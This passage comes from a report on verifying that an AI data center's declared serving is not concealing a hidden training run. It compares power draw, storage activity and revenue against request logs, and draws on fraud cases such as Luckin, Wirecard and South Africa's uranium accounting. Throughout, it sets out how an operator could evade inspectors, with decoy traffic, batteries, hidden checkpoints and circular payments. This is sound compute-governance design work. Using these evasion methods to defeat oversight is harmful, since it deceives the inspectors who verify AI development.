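| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, 10 million times a second | One H200 | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | May not carry over to other chips or work |
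| Kimpson | Supply current, 200,000 times a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% of windows for all five types of disguise | Needs a complete and honest reference |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Total power, 20 times a second | Simulated data center | 87% of runs within a day for the best disguise | No measurements from a real facility |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises and definitions of success. Gargiulo and Kulp also raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update.

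Even a low error rate is a problem on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, about 2,100 of 70,000 serving chips would be wrongly labelled at any time. To reduce false alarms, an inspector could require many chips to look suspicious together, since a large training run uses many chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of their disguised runs on several chips, but none of those runs used more than eight.

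Classifiers may also fail on unfamiliar honest work. Kimpson ran his own recordings through two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed a run in which training and serving shared the chip. An inspector could not have known in advance which one to trust.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will remain the hardest clue to disguise, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as reading it. This difference limits what an operator can hide if the inspector knows how much text the chip processed. In a hidden run, though, the inspector doesn't know that, and the A100 measurements show how much the energy per operation can vary. Energy measurements will probably be more informative when the inspector also has a record of the requests that were supposed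 to use the energy.

### Matching power to request traffic

The network tap provides such a record. The inspector first runs the declared model under observation and measures the cluster's idle power, the energy needed to read a prompt token and the energy needed to write an output token. It treats prompts and answers separately because they use chips so differently, and it leaves out cached tokens. It can then calculate the expected power for each minute:

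Expected power = idle power + prompt tokens per second × joules per prompt token + output tokens per second × joules per output token

The token counts come from the log, and the tap confirms when the corresponding traffic crossed the boundary. Averaging over a minute smooths out the bursts from individual requests.

Suppose the imaginary operator claims all 100,000 chips are serving and pads its traffic to match. At night, the genuine traffic and the padding fall by half, while the hidden training continues. The table uses the power figures from the start of this section and assumes that serving power above the idle level is proportional to traffic.

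| | Full traffic | Half traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power if all 100,000 chips serve | 70.0 MW | 46.5 MW |
| Measured power | 78.7 MW | 62.3 MW |
| Unexplained power | 8.7 MW | 15.8 MW |
| Unexplained share of expected power | 12% | 34% |

The training is easiest to detect in quiet hours, when there is less serving to hide it. Power should fall by 23.5 megawatts from busy to quiet hours, but it falls by only 16.5 because just 70% of the chips respond to the change in traffic. This comparison is useful even if the inspector has misjudged the idle power, since a constant error affects both readings equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

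The operator could slow the training whenever traffic falls. To reproduce the expected drop in power, it would have to cut training work by about 31% during those hours, and the constant excess of 8.7 megawatts would remain. The operator would lose less training by sending more padding at night, so that traffic appears high enough to explain the power use. A close match between power and traffic is therefore weak evidence of the declared serving until replay has ruled out padding.

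### Batching, cooling and batteries

Even an honest operator's electricity use won't match the formula exactly. Larger batches of requests use less energy per token. When traffic falls, batches shrink and each token takes more energy, so power falls proportionally less than traffic, as it also would if the operator were hiding training.

Batch size can strongly affect energy use. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 4,096 images instead of 512, the server drew about a third more power but finished so much sooner that it used only a quarter of the energy. Batch size may not affect serving as much, and services also try to avoid small batches by switching off part of the cluster. The inspector should therefore measure energy per token at several traffic levels. Exact replay already requires the operator to log which requests the server processed together, so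 the inspector could use that log too.

Cooling responds more slowly than the servers do, so pumps and chillers may keep running after a burst of requests ends. They also use less electricity on cold nights, when traffic is low too. An inspector with only a whole-building meter could mistake either effect for a change in computing. Metering the servers separately would avoid most of this problem. In the server room that Latif and colleagues used, for example, the cooling unit and the server drew power from different distribution units in the same rack.

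A battery could hide a training rhythm more easily than it could fake the expected match between electricity use and traffic. If the 30,000 training chips draw 30% less power while they exchange gradients, a battery could level out that swing by storing and releasing about half a kilowatt-hour in each step. To imitate the expected night-time drop, it would have to lower the reading by 7 megawatts for eight hours. That would take about 56 megawatt-hours, roughly 100,000 times as much. The battery would then have to recharge, so the day's total wouldn't fall.

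An honest operator may install the smaller kind of battery because large power swings are bad for the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. A battery that smooths out the power swings from training has to charge and discharge in time with them, so its current shows the same rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, the inspector will need many more meters, closer to the chips.

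None of these power studies tests whether electricity use matches request traffic, either across a cluster or on a single chip. Kimpson measured only current, and the simulated data center has no network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded how much data moved in and out of each chip, but not what crossed a data center's boundary. A proper test would need a working cluster with network taps and power meters, several weeks of ordinary customer demand, and a team that knows exactly how the inspector will look for training and tries to hide it.

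## Checking declared serving against storage activity

The checkpoints that protect a long training run against hardware failures leave traces in storage. At the failure rate used earlier, one per 50,000 chip-hours, the 30,000 hidden chips would have an unexpected failure about every 100 minutes. Because the chips work in step, any one failure can stop the whole run.

### What training and serving read and write

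Training reads a dataset and writes checkpoints. According to *Running LLM Checkpointing Benchmark using DLIO* (Zheng, 2025), reading is the lighter load for language models. Ten trillion tokens at three bytes each take up about 30 terabytes, which is only about six megabytes a second if read over two months. The inspector therefore can't find dataset reads by volume, and would have to fingerprint the files and make the operator explain what each one is for.

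A server reads the model's parameters, or weights, when it starts, and it writes logs and perhaps the customers' conversations. It may also write a key-value cache, which stores the numbers (keys and values) that the model computes for each token and needs again for every later one. The cached tokens in DeepSeek's figures are those whose keys and values were already stored in such a cache. These caches soon outgrow the memory of the chips and servers. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of flash storage for serving, calls moving them to solid-state drives standard practice and finds that services reuse most of them within minutes.

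*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes servers with a single storage link that carries datasets, checkpoints and caches.

### The checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes in a 16-bit format. They are enough to serve the model, but continuing its training exactly also requires the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 more bytes per parameter for this state, which consists of a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages. A full checkpoint therefore takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes, seven times as much as the weights.

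MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, gives slightly higher estimates for a model of this size. One is 15 terabytes, including 13.2 terabytes for the optimizer, and its *Benchmark Suite Results* page lists 18 terabytes.

How much the operator writes in a day depends mainly on how often it saves. MLCommons' rule of thumb is about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, which would mean one every five minutes for the hidden run. Companies write to shared storage less often than that. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, gives the example of an 800-billion-parameter run whose checkpoints arrived every 40 minutes. For the trillion-parameter model, the two intervals give:

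Every 5 minutes: 288 × 14 terabytes = 4,032 terabytes a day

Every 40 minutes: 36 × 14 terabytes = 504 terabytes a day

### Why volume is ambiguous

If serving wrote only logs, the hidden run's 504 terabytes a day of checkpoints, saved at 40-minute intervals, might stand out. Serving also writes caches, which make the checkpoints much harder to detect. In *Gandalf*, Irawan, Du and colleagues (2026) took two one-day traces of people using the coding agent Claude Code and estimated that the same requests would generate 81 to 98 terabytes of cache a day on a small model and 199 to 240 on a large one. Three such groups of users on the large model would generate more data than the hidden run's checkpoints.

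A per-token calculation supports the same conclusion. *Characterizing Predictability—Throughput Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt of about 94 tokens produced a cache file of 11.75 megabytes, or 125 kilobytes per token. The text of each token takes up about four bytes. At 125 kilobytes per token, four billion new tokens would fill 504 terabytes. DeepSeek processed 434 billion new tokens in its day of serving, counting output and uncached input.

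DeepSeek's models have unusually compact caches, which makes the comparison unfair. But if the service saved all of the day's caches to disk, they would total about 5,400 terabytes even at a tenth of the size, more than ten times as much as the checkpoints.

The inspection also makes storage activity harder to interpret, because the readable originals kept for the boundary tap could add about 3,450 terabytes a day. The operator should keep them on separate drives so that nobody has to search through them for checkpoints.

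### Write size and timing

Checkpoints and caches differ in write pattern as well as volume. A training run saves roughly the same amount of data at fairly regular intervals, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that the chips contribute nearly equal shares. Serving systems write caches in small pieces throughout the day. For example, Wu and colleagues' system writes a block to disk after about every 64 tokens the model produces.

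Lockwood's study shows how much an outsider can learn from such patterns. He works for VAST Data, whose storage systems serve many large AI clusters, and he couldn't observe the chips directly. Using only storage records, he grouped more than 85,000 checkpoints into 40 training runs and estimated the size of each model. He assumed 14 bytes per parameter, which he thinks makes the estimates uncertain by about 15%.

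The operators in these studies of checkpoints and caches weren't hiding anything, however. None of the studies tests whether storage records would expose a deliberate cheater, and nobody is known to have run such a test. StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results* reports that the industry's standard storage benchmark now includes a cache test alongside its checkpoint test. The benchmark could supply examples of both patterns, but it measures speed and doesn't test whether anyone can tell the patterns apart.

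The inspector needs records with fine time resolution to see the pattern. Lockwood found that checkpoints reached shared storage at 50 to 200 gigabytes a second, so 14 terabytes would take between 70 seconds and five minutes. Some systems are faster, and ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds. An hourly total would combine such a burst with everything else written that hour.

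An operator could also write each checkpoint slowly enough to remove the burst. Writing 14 terabytes evenly over 40 minutes requires about six gigabytes a second. Slower writing increases the risk that a server fails before its part of the copy is safe. In almost all of Lockwood's runs, copying took up less than 10% of the time between checkpoints.

The inspector should also search for writes smaller than 14 terabytes. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the weights by a factor of 16 and the optimizer state by a factor of 2, which would shrink the example checkpoint to about 6 terabytes. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of a model's layers at a time during the later stages of training, and uses up to 22.6 times less total checkpoint storage than another space-saving method.

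### Later reads

A service stores caches to read them again, while a training run reads a checkpoint only when it restarts. Large amounts of data that are written but never read back might therefore suggest training. In the agent sessions that Wu and colleagues recorded, more than 95% of the tokens in a typical request were already in the cache, so a cluster that really is serving agents should read a lot of data from storage.

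Measurements by He and colleagues show how easily this check could make an honest operator look dishonest. They sent 100 short requests at a time to a model and recorded how much data was written to and read from the drive. With identical requests, an older version of the caching software wrote 1.62 gigabytes and read almost nothing, because the server's memory still held copies. A newer version wrote 12 megabytes and read 1.16 gigabytes. When the prompts varied, the newer version wrote between 2 and 5 gigabytes and read almost nothing, since there was little to reuse. The two versions ran with different drives, and longer conversations would probably produce more reads. Still, the same requests produced nearly opposite records, so an inspector has to know the software and its settings before interpreting storage activity.

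Reads could be more useful after a failure, because serving never needs the optimizer's state. If a group of servers loads 14 terabytes for a model with 2 terabytes of weights, the operator would need a very good explanation. The inspector would have to separate these reads from ordinary cache reads, which DeepSeek reports peaking at about 40 gigabytes a second in its storage system.

### Agreement with declared cache use

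The token log gives the inspector something to compare the totals with. As the DeepSeek example showed, a log can list cached tokens separately from new ones. The expected cache writes are:

New tokens × cache bytes per token × share of the cache saved to disk

The model's design determines the bytes per token, which the inspector can measure on a reference machine. The share saved to disk is the weak point of the check, because it depends on a policy that the operator can change at any time. Honest operators have good reason to change it to reduce drive wear. Irawan and colleagues calculate that, under heavy use, even a 30-terabyte drive can exhaust its rated number of writes in less than a year. In simulations on three traces, their policy wrote 2 to 6.5 times less than the rival policy with the fewest cache misses, with about the same hit rate.

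A cheating operator could declare that it saves everything while actually using a policy like this. In the DeepSeek-sized example, halving the real cache writes would make room for 2,700 terabytes of other data a day, five times what saving the checkpoints every 40 minutes requires.

The number of cached tokens also limits how much an honest service should read from storage, since it has no reason to load more cache than the log records it using. But this limit is too high to expose a single restart. If each of DeepSeek's 342 billion cached tokens took 12.5 kilobytes, an honest service could read about 4,300 terabytes a day, and loading one checkpoint would add 0.3%.

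### Asking what the stored data is

The inspector will probably learn more by checking the contents of a few files than by measuring the size of all of them. Cankaya thinks a storage tap could fingerprint all the traffic on its links, provided the operator keeps the data until the inspector has checked it. The inspector could then pick stored blocks at random and have the replay facility recompute them from the prompts they supposedly belong to. Rounding would cause small differences between the stored and recomputed blocks, but a block containing part of an optimizer's state wouldn't resemble the cache of any conversation.

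The inspector needs only a small sample. If checkpoints make up 504 of the roughly 5,900 terabytes written in a day, a sample of 50 equal-sized blocks has a 99% chance of including part of a checkpoint. If the operator writes only one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day, the inspector needs about 1,200 blocks for a 95% chance.

The operator would have to retain a lot of data, though perhaps not much more than it already does. DeepSeek's V4.1 keeps caches on disk for at least 72 hours, according to Irawan and colleagues. At 5,400 terabytes a day, three days of caches come to about 16 petabytes, a little over 1% of a year's boundary originals. The idea is untested. It would fail if the operator could delete a block before the draw and claim that routine cleaning had removed it, so the rules would have to set a minimum retention time for everything the tap fingerprints.

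Reinforcement learning is a problem here too, because size, timing and reads can't distinguish it from serving. Wu and colleagues collected their agent sessions from DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning runs, so the small writes, long conversations and frequent reads that look like typical serving were part of training. Recomputing the cached blocks might reveal the difference, because hidden training changes the weights, and the changed model's caches would gradually stop matching those the declared model produces.

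### Checkpoints the inspector can't see

All of these checks assume that checkpoints pass a point the inspector monitors. The operator could simply save less often, but at the scale of the hidden run this quickly becomes expensive. If failures strike at random every 100 minutes on average, and each one sends the run back to its last saved copy, the training time grows by a factor of:

(e^x − 1) ÷ x, where x is the interval between checkpoints divided by 100 minutes

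Saving every five minutes adds 2.5% to training time, and every 40 minutes adds 23%. Saving every four hours makes training take more than four times as long. If the run saved only once a day, it would practically never finish, because it would almost never get through a whole day without a failure.

Operators avoid this by keeping frequent copies close to the chips, as honest companies routinely do. Lockwood infers that these companies save often to drives inside the servers and only occasionally copy the result to shared storage. A local save takes one or two seconds, according to SNIA (2026), a storage industry association. A tap on the storage network misses these local copies. The operator loses them only if a whole server fails, and Lockwood cites a Meta finding that such failures made up 5% of all failures in one large run. At the same share, the hidden run would have about five whole-server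 failures a week.

Copies in memory are even harder to find. Han and colleagues' system keeps one copy in the server's own memory and another in a neighbouring server, so it can recover even if a server fails. The neighbour is in the same rack, so the copy needn't pass through a tap between racks. The servers have enough memory for this, since 14 terabytes spread over the 3,750 servers that would hold 30,000 chips is less than 4 gigabytes per server.

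Only a failure that disables the whole rack, such as a power cut, destroys both copies. Han and colleagues describe such failures as rare. An operator who relied on memory and wrote one checkpoint a day to shared storage would lose about half a day's work in each such failure, and the inspector would see 14 terabytes written a day instead of 504. An operator who wrote nothing to disk would risk losing the entire run. Han and colleagues tested their system on only 16 chips, with models of up to 40 billion parameters, so its reliability on tens of thousands of chips is uncertain.

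The inspector could raise that risk by having the servers' memory wiped at unpredictable times. The operator would then need a copy on a drive, so the inspector would have to examine the drives inside the servers as well as the shared ones. The wipes would also make honest operators lose their caches and reload their models, which limits how often anyone would agree to them.

An operator can send checkpoints to durable storage over an unmonitored path without losing reliability, but this takes extra equipment, which an inspector may find by tracing the cables. The path doesn't have to be a secret cable, because some data centers, as Cankaya notes, run storage and other traffic through shared switches. Storage data on the network between chips isn't suspicious in itself, since Wu and colleagues' system deliberately sends caches that way to use idle bandwidth.

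## Checking declared serving against revenue and customer accounts

The checks so far measure what the machines did, so decoy requests can pass all of them. Payment is evidence that someone outside the company wanted the answers.

Payments can also expose work that the token log omits. If the 30,000 hidden chips in the imaginary cluster were training a model for an outside client, the client's payments would have no matching tokens.

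### From the token log to the customer

The inspector follows a sample of accounts from the operator's log to the customer's own records:

1. The operator commits to its token log, customer list, contracts and invoices, and the inspector then draws the sample.
2. For each sampled account, the inspector multiplies the logged tokens of each type by the contract price, subtracts discounts and credits, and compares the result with the invoice.
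3. The inspector gets the receipts directly from the operator's bank or payment processor, and checks the amount, the date and the name of the payer.
4. The inspector asks the customer how many tokens it used and what it paid. The usage figures should come from the customer's own software, and the reply should go straight to the inspector.
5. The inspector draws another sample from the bank receipts and traces each payment back to an invoice and log entries.

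Most of the evidence comes from the bank and the customers, because the invoices may only repeat what is in the log. Only the sample of bank receipts could expose the training client, who would never appear in a sample drawn from the log.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an idea of what a real customer list looks like. It filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, an amended version counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had brought in at least $10 million. If an inspector drew 300 of these customers with equal probability, only about six would be among the largest 250. Drawing tokens at random instead of customers would include more of the large ones. It is also safer than drawing dollars, because a fake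 customer with a steep discount could account for many tokens but very little money.

Many real customers will ignore the inspector's letter asking them to confirm their purchases, but a customer that exists only on paper will probably confirm promptly. An inspector who counts only the replies could therefore be relying on too many fake customers. The inspector can still check with the bank for payments from customers that didn't reply. For those that did, the inspector should find out who owns them, how long they have existed, and whether they do anything that requires a language model.

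The inspector can also open accounts under other names, send known requests, and check that the right token counts appear in the log and on the bill. This tests whether the operator records its customers' use honestly, but it can't show that the other customers are real.

### What a million dollars buys

Even a genuine payment is only a rough guide to how many tokens the customer used. In September 2026, the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table shows what $1 million could buy, using an assumed discount and an assumed price for cached input.

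| Purchase | Tokens for $1 million |
|---|---|
| Output at list price | 50 billion |
| Output at a 30% discount | 71 billion |
| Nine input tokens for each output token, at list price | 179 billion |
| Input at list price | 250 billion |
| Cached input at a tenth of the input price | 2.5 trillion |

The same payment could therefore cover 50 times as many tokens in one case as in another. The contracts and the breakdown of token types would narrow the range considerably, but both come from the operator unless the customer supplies its own copies.

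Subscriptions further weaken the link between revenue and tokens served. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, but individuals can pay a fixed monthly price. The company can also move work from one kind of billing to another. According to Schmalbach's *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried*, Anthropic announced that from 15 June 2026 some automated use would stop counting toward subscription limits. That use would draw on a separate monthly credit, then cost extra at per-token rates. An inspector might therefore find the same prompt to the same model covered by a subscription, drawn from a credit or charged by the token.

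Average spending per user doesn't help much either. Business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At Opus 5.5's list prices, $75 would buy 3.75 million output tokens or almost 19 million input tokens.

A customer with a prepaid contract may pay $1 million in January and use the tokens gradually until December, or never use some of them, so the inspector has to compare total payments with total use over the whole contract. Sales through resellers can also cause a mismatch. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount billed through cloud providers as revenue and lists the providers' share as an expense. If a provider deducts its share before passing the money on, even an honest company's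 bank receipts will be smaller than its reported revenue.

Anthropic's figures suggest that an inspector who skipped these details and compared a company's total revenue with its total computing would go badly wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and had revenue of $1.16 billion. A year later it spent $2.38 billion and had revenue of $16.29 billion, so revenue per dollar of serving cost had risen sixfold.

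An inspector who applied the 2025 ratio to the 2026 revenue would have expected $14.3 billion of serving costs. Anthropic's whole computing bill was $8.95 billion, so serving customers would have seemed to account for all of it. But Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the bill was for training, research and internal use. Anthropic wasn't hiding this, but an operator that wanted to hide such work from this check could have done so.

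The ratio can also fall. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and computing expenses of $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, down from $2.08 in the previous quarter. One reason is that the company had bought more short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity under long contracts.

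Revenue is more useful for testing whether a claim of paid serving is plausible. Suppose the imaginary operator claims that its 30,000 hidden chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second for paying customers. It would need to show sales of 5.2 trillion extra output tokens a day. Those tokens would cost $104 million a day at Opus 5.5's list price, or $11 million at the much lower price that DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025. The operator could much more easily claim that the chips served people who didn't pay.

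### Serving that earns nothing

Honest companies do a lot of unpaid serving through free accounts, trial credits, and constant use by their own employees and research agents. The table shows how Tom's Hardware divides Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026. The first amount comes directly from the company's accounts, and the other two are estimates.

| Use | Cost | Share of the bill |
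|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

Even a perfect audit of invoices, payments and customers would cover only about a quarter of this spending. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the spending, so an outsider can't recalculate the shares. The shares are also of dollars, not chip-hours, and the two can differ because the company uses several types of chip at different prices.

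Requests from free users cross the boundary tap, and the inspector can have them replayed. But the operator can invent free users more easily than paying customers, because a free account needs no contract or payment. The inspector could compare the declared number of users with download counts from app stores and estimates from companies that measure web traffic. That might expose an operator that had invented most of its users, but probably not one that had overstated their number by 20%.

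Internal use is the bigger problem. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, so an AI company can plausibly claim to be one of its own heaviest users. If an agent working on the company's code runs in the same data center as the model, its requests never cross the boundary, nobody receives a bill, and the only record is the operator's log.

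Suppose that 55,000 chips in the imaginary cluster serve customers, 15,000 run research agents and 30,000 train the hidden model. The operator declares that the agents use 45,000. The invoices, bank receipts and customers' replies all match the 55,000 chips, so they don't reveal the training, which the operator has counted as internal use.

The inspector should therefore check internal use as a separate account. The operator could run its agents on a fixed group of chips with a network tap at the group's edge, commit to a log of every internal request, and submit a sample for replay. Network links too slow to carry gradients would also help, though not against reinforcement learning, which looks much like agent work.

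The inspector could also ask what the agents produced. At 2,000 tokens a second each, 45,000 chips would write 7.8 trillion tokens a day. A company the size of Anthropic, with 5,300 employees, would have to explain what it did with 1.5 billion tokens per employee per day. Some of that work should be visible in its code history, with dates and the names of the people who reviewed the changes.

### Counting Luckin Coffee's customers

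Outsiders once tested the reported sales of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on a US stock exchange, by counting the people who walked into its shops. Wharton's *Luckin Case Study* (2022) explains that the company sold everything through its own app. Luckin therefore held the record of every sale, and a false record would have been hard to spot from the company's own data.

Late in 2019, a group that suspected Luckin of exaggerating its sales sent 1,510 investigators to its shops, where they counted customers, using their phones to film them, according to *The Big China Short* (Binder, 2020). They selected the shops by city and type of location, and recorded 981 complete business days. They collected 11,260 hours of video from 620 shops, according to TechNode's *Luckin shares dip further despite refuting fraud claims* (2020). From this, an anonymous 89-page report concluded that Luckin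 had inflated the number of items sold per shop per day by at least 69% in the third quarter of 2019 and 88% in the fourth.

Muddy Waters Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), published the report on Twitter on 31 January 2020. *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations* (Ding, 2020) reports that Luckin denied the allegations and that Citron Research, another short seller, defended the company.

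The dispute was partly about sampling. In *Luckin Coffee (LK)*, J Capital Research criticises a competing survey that followed only ten shops. Five were of a type that made up 4% of the chain and took 23% more orders than other shops. That imbalance alone would raise the average by only about 10%, so the small sample size was probably the more serious weakness. J Capital Research was also betting against Luckin, but anyone could check its point about the sample.

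In April 2020, Luckin disclosed that an internal investigation had found about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) in fabricated transactions, although Fortune (2020) noted that nobody had independently verified the figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the company that December in a complaint, quoted by NYU Law, that alleges more than 2.12 billion yuan in fabricated sales. According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020), Luckin created the sales through related parties, and employees concealed them with a fake operations database and altered bank records. Luckin agreed to pay $180 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

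The video count found a real fraud but didn't measure its size precisely. The SEC says Luckin overstated its revenue by 45% in the period ending in September 2019, while the anonymous report put the overstatement of items per shop at 69%. These are different quantities, so they needn't agree. The SEC credits the annual external audit with discovering the misconduct, and it isn't clear how much the video influenced the auditors.

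Still, the count worked without any of Luckin's own records. An inspector comparing the sales database with the bank records the company supplied might have found that they agreed, because employees had falsified both. An inspector of an AI cluster can't film people using a chatbot, so the nearest equivalent is to ask randomly chosen customers how many requests their own software sent during particular hours and compare the answers with the log.

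### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

That comparison depends on reaching the real customer. The Wirecard case shows how confirmations can go wrong. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. When its auditor, EY, tried to confirm the balances, the banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were forgeries. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

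EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not obtained account information directly from a bank in Singapore where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY said Wirecard's collapse resulted from an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries.

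An inspector could make the same mistake by writing to customers at addresses from the operator's list. The inspector should find the contact details independently, for example in a public company register, and accept replies only from those contacts. Inquiries to a bank should go to its head office, not to a branch or employee that the operator recommends.

Resellers create a similar risk. Wirecard attributed much of its business to partner companies that processed payments on its behalf. After a special audit, KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't establish whether the revenue from these partners had existed. An AI company might likewise have a large reseller that confirms every purchase but can't or won't identify the people who used the tokens. The inspector should count those tokens as confirmed only after reaching some of the users.

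### Payments that return to the operator

In a circular payment, the operator gives money to an affiliated company, perhaps as a loan or an investment, and the affiliate uses it to buy tokens. The invoice, the bank receipt and the customer's confirmation are then all genuine, even though the money came from the operator.

Circular payments cost the operator much less than the sales they generate, because the money comes back. If each round takes ten days, about $114 million could produce sales of $11 million a day, and the operator would lose only fees and taxes. It would still have to use chip time to serve the requests, as with any decoys. Circular payments therefore help an operator most when the purchased requests need much less computing than the inspector's conversion rates assume.

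To find such payments, the inspector has to trace where the customer's money came from in the preceding months. It should look for common owners, loans from the operator, and purchases the customer couldn't otherwise afford. The operator's bank records alone might not reveal the connection, because the money can pass through several companies before it returns.

Money also moves in both directions between honest AI companies and their partners. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon and Google also resell Claude. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes accounts in which about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main investors.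 None of this suggests invented sales, and an inspector who treated every payment between connected companies as suspicious would have to question a large part of the industry's revenue.

A state-owned operator with state-owned customers is harder to check. A ministry can tell a state company to buy tokens and raise the company's budget by the same amount. The state as a whole spends nothing, and the company has no reason to object to useless requests because the ministry covers their cost. The company can still truthfully confirm the purchase. Some genuine customers, such as the armed forces, would refuse to answer. The inspector should therefore give purchases by domestic state bodies little weight and check the work as if it were internal use.

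### Foreign customers and the cost of asking them

Customers in other countries usually spend their own money and keep their records out of the operator's reach. They may also face prosecution at home if they lie to an inspector. A foreign company's confirmation of its usage from its own logs is probably the best financial evidence available, unless the operator secretly owns the company.

Foreign payment firms can help verify the many small subscribers whom an inspector could never contact individually. A card network can see how many different cards paid, which banks issued them, and how often people demanded refunds. An operator might buy a few thousand subscriptions through affiliates, but imitating millions of ordinary cardholders would be far harder. However, the payment firm doesn't know how many tokens each subscriber used.

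Foreign evidence also covers only foreign demand. If a fifth of the imaginary cluster's declared serving goes abroad, foreign evidence could support the declared work of at most 20,000 chips. The work of the other 80,000 would have to be checked against domestic records.

Collecting this evidence reduces customers' privacy. A confirmation shows the inspector who uses the service and how heavily, which could reveal that a company is preparing a new product. Card records can identify individuals. If the inspector works for a rival government, some customers may prefer to change suppliers, so even an honest operator could lose business by agreeing to the checks.

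The inspector can reduce these drawbacks by asking for less information. An audit firm that both sides accept could hold the customer list and ask each sampled customer whether its usage in a given month was within 5% of the logged amount. The firm would tell the inspector only how many customers agreed, how many disagreed and how many didn't reply. Payment firms could supply monthly totals by country, without names. Neither check requires anyone to read a prompt. But the inspector would have to trust the audit firm to find the real customers, so the inspector should be allowed to watch how the firm obtains their contact details and to repeat a few of the inquiries, with those customers' consent.

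## Cases in which comparing records exposed or missed concealment

None of the studies described so far compared a full set of records from an operator with something to hide. Inspectors in other fields have done this for decades, sometimes against governments that were concealing weapons programs. In most of the cases below, later events showed how much of the truth the inspectors had found by comparing records.

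### South Africa's uranium

In September 1991 South Africa accepted international inspection of all its nuclear material. In October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory that included highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a much larger stream with less, called the tails.

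The International Atomic Energy Agency's member states asked it to check that South Africa's list of its uranium was complete. Inspectors could weigh the uranium on the list, but not any that South Africa might have left off, so they had to work out from old records how much the country's plants had produced and compare that with the declared stock.

The most important facility was a pilot plant that made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa at first offered only its operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. They then received the accounting records, the import history, the yearly losses the operator had calculated for its own financial audits, and the plant's electricity consumption. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many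 had survived from the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked records at random and looked more closely at periods when production had fluctuated.

Electricity data are a useful check because enrichment uses so much power. A plant that secretly enriched extra uranium would have used more power, or run for more hours, than its declared production required. The inspectors compared the plant's electricity data with its running times and settings and with its registers of what went in and came out. These records agreed with one another and with the declared production over the plant's fifteen years.

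The electricity data for South Africa's enrichment plant went back only to 1980. By the second half of 1979, the plant had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, and an accident had then stopped production. The electricity comparison therefore couldn't test any of the uranium in the country's first bomb.

The electricity and production records also came from the same source, South Africa's state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the plant. The inspectors took many of their own measurements of the remaining uranium, but for the plant's history they depended on the party they were checking.

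### The uranium-235 discrepancy

One comparison didn't work out. An enrichment plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts should balance:

Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the tails

The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in this balance at the pilot plant, and another at a newer plant that made only low-enriched uranium for power stations. The Agency didn't publish the size of either. It suggested that poor measurements might explain them, since the pilot plant's managers had seen little financial value in the tails and had no formal program for keeping measurements of them accurate.

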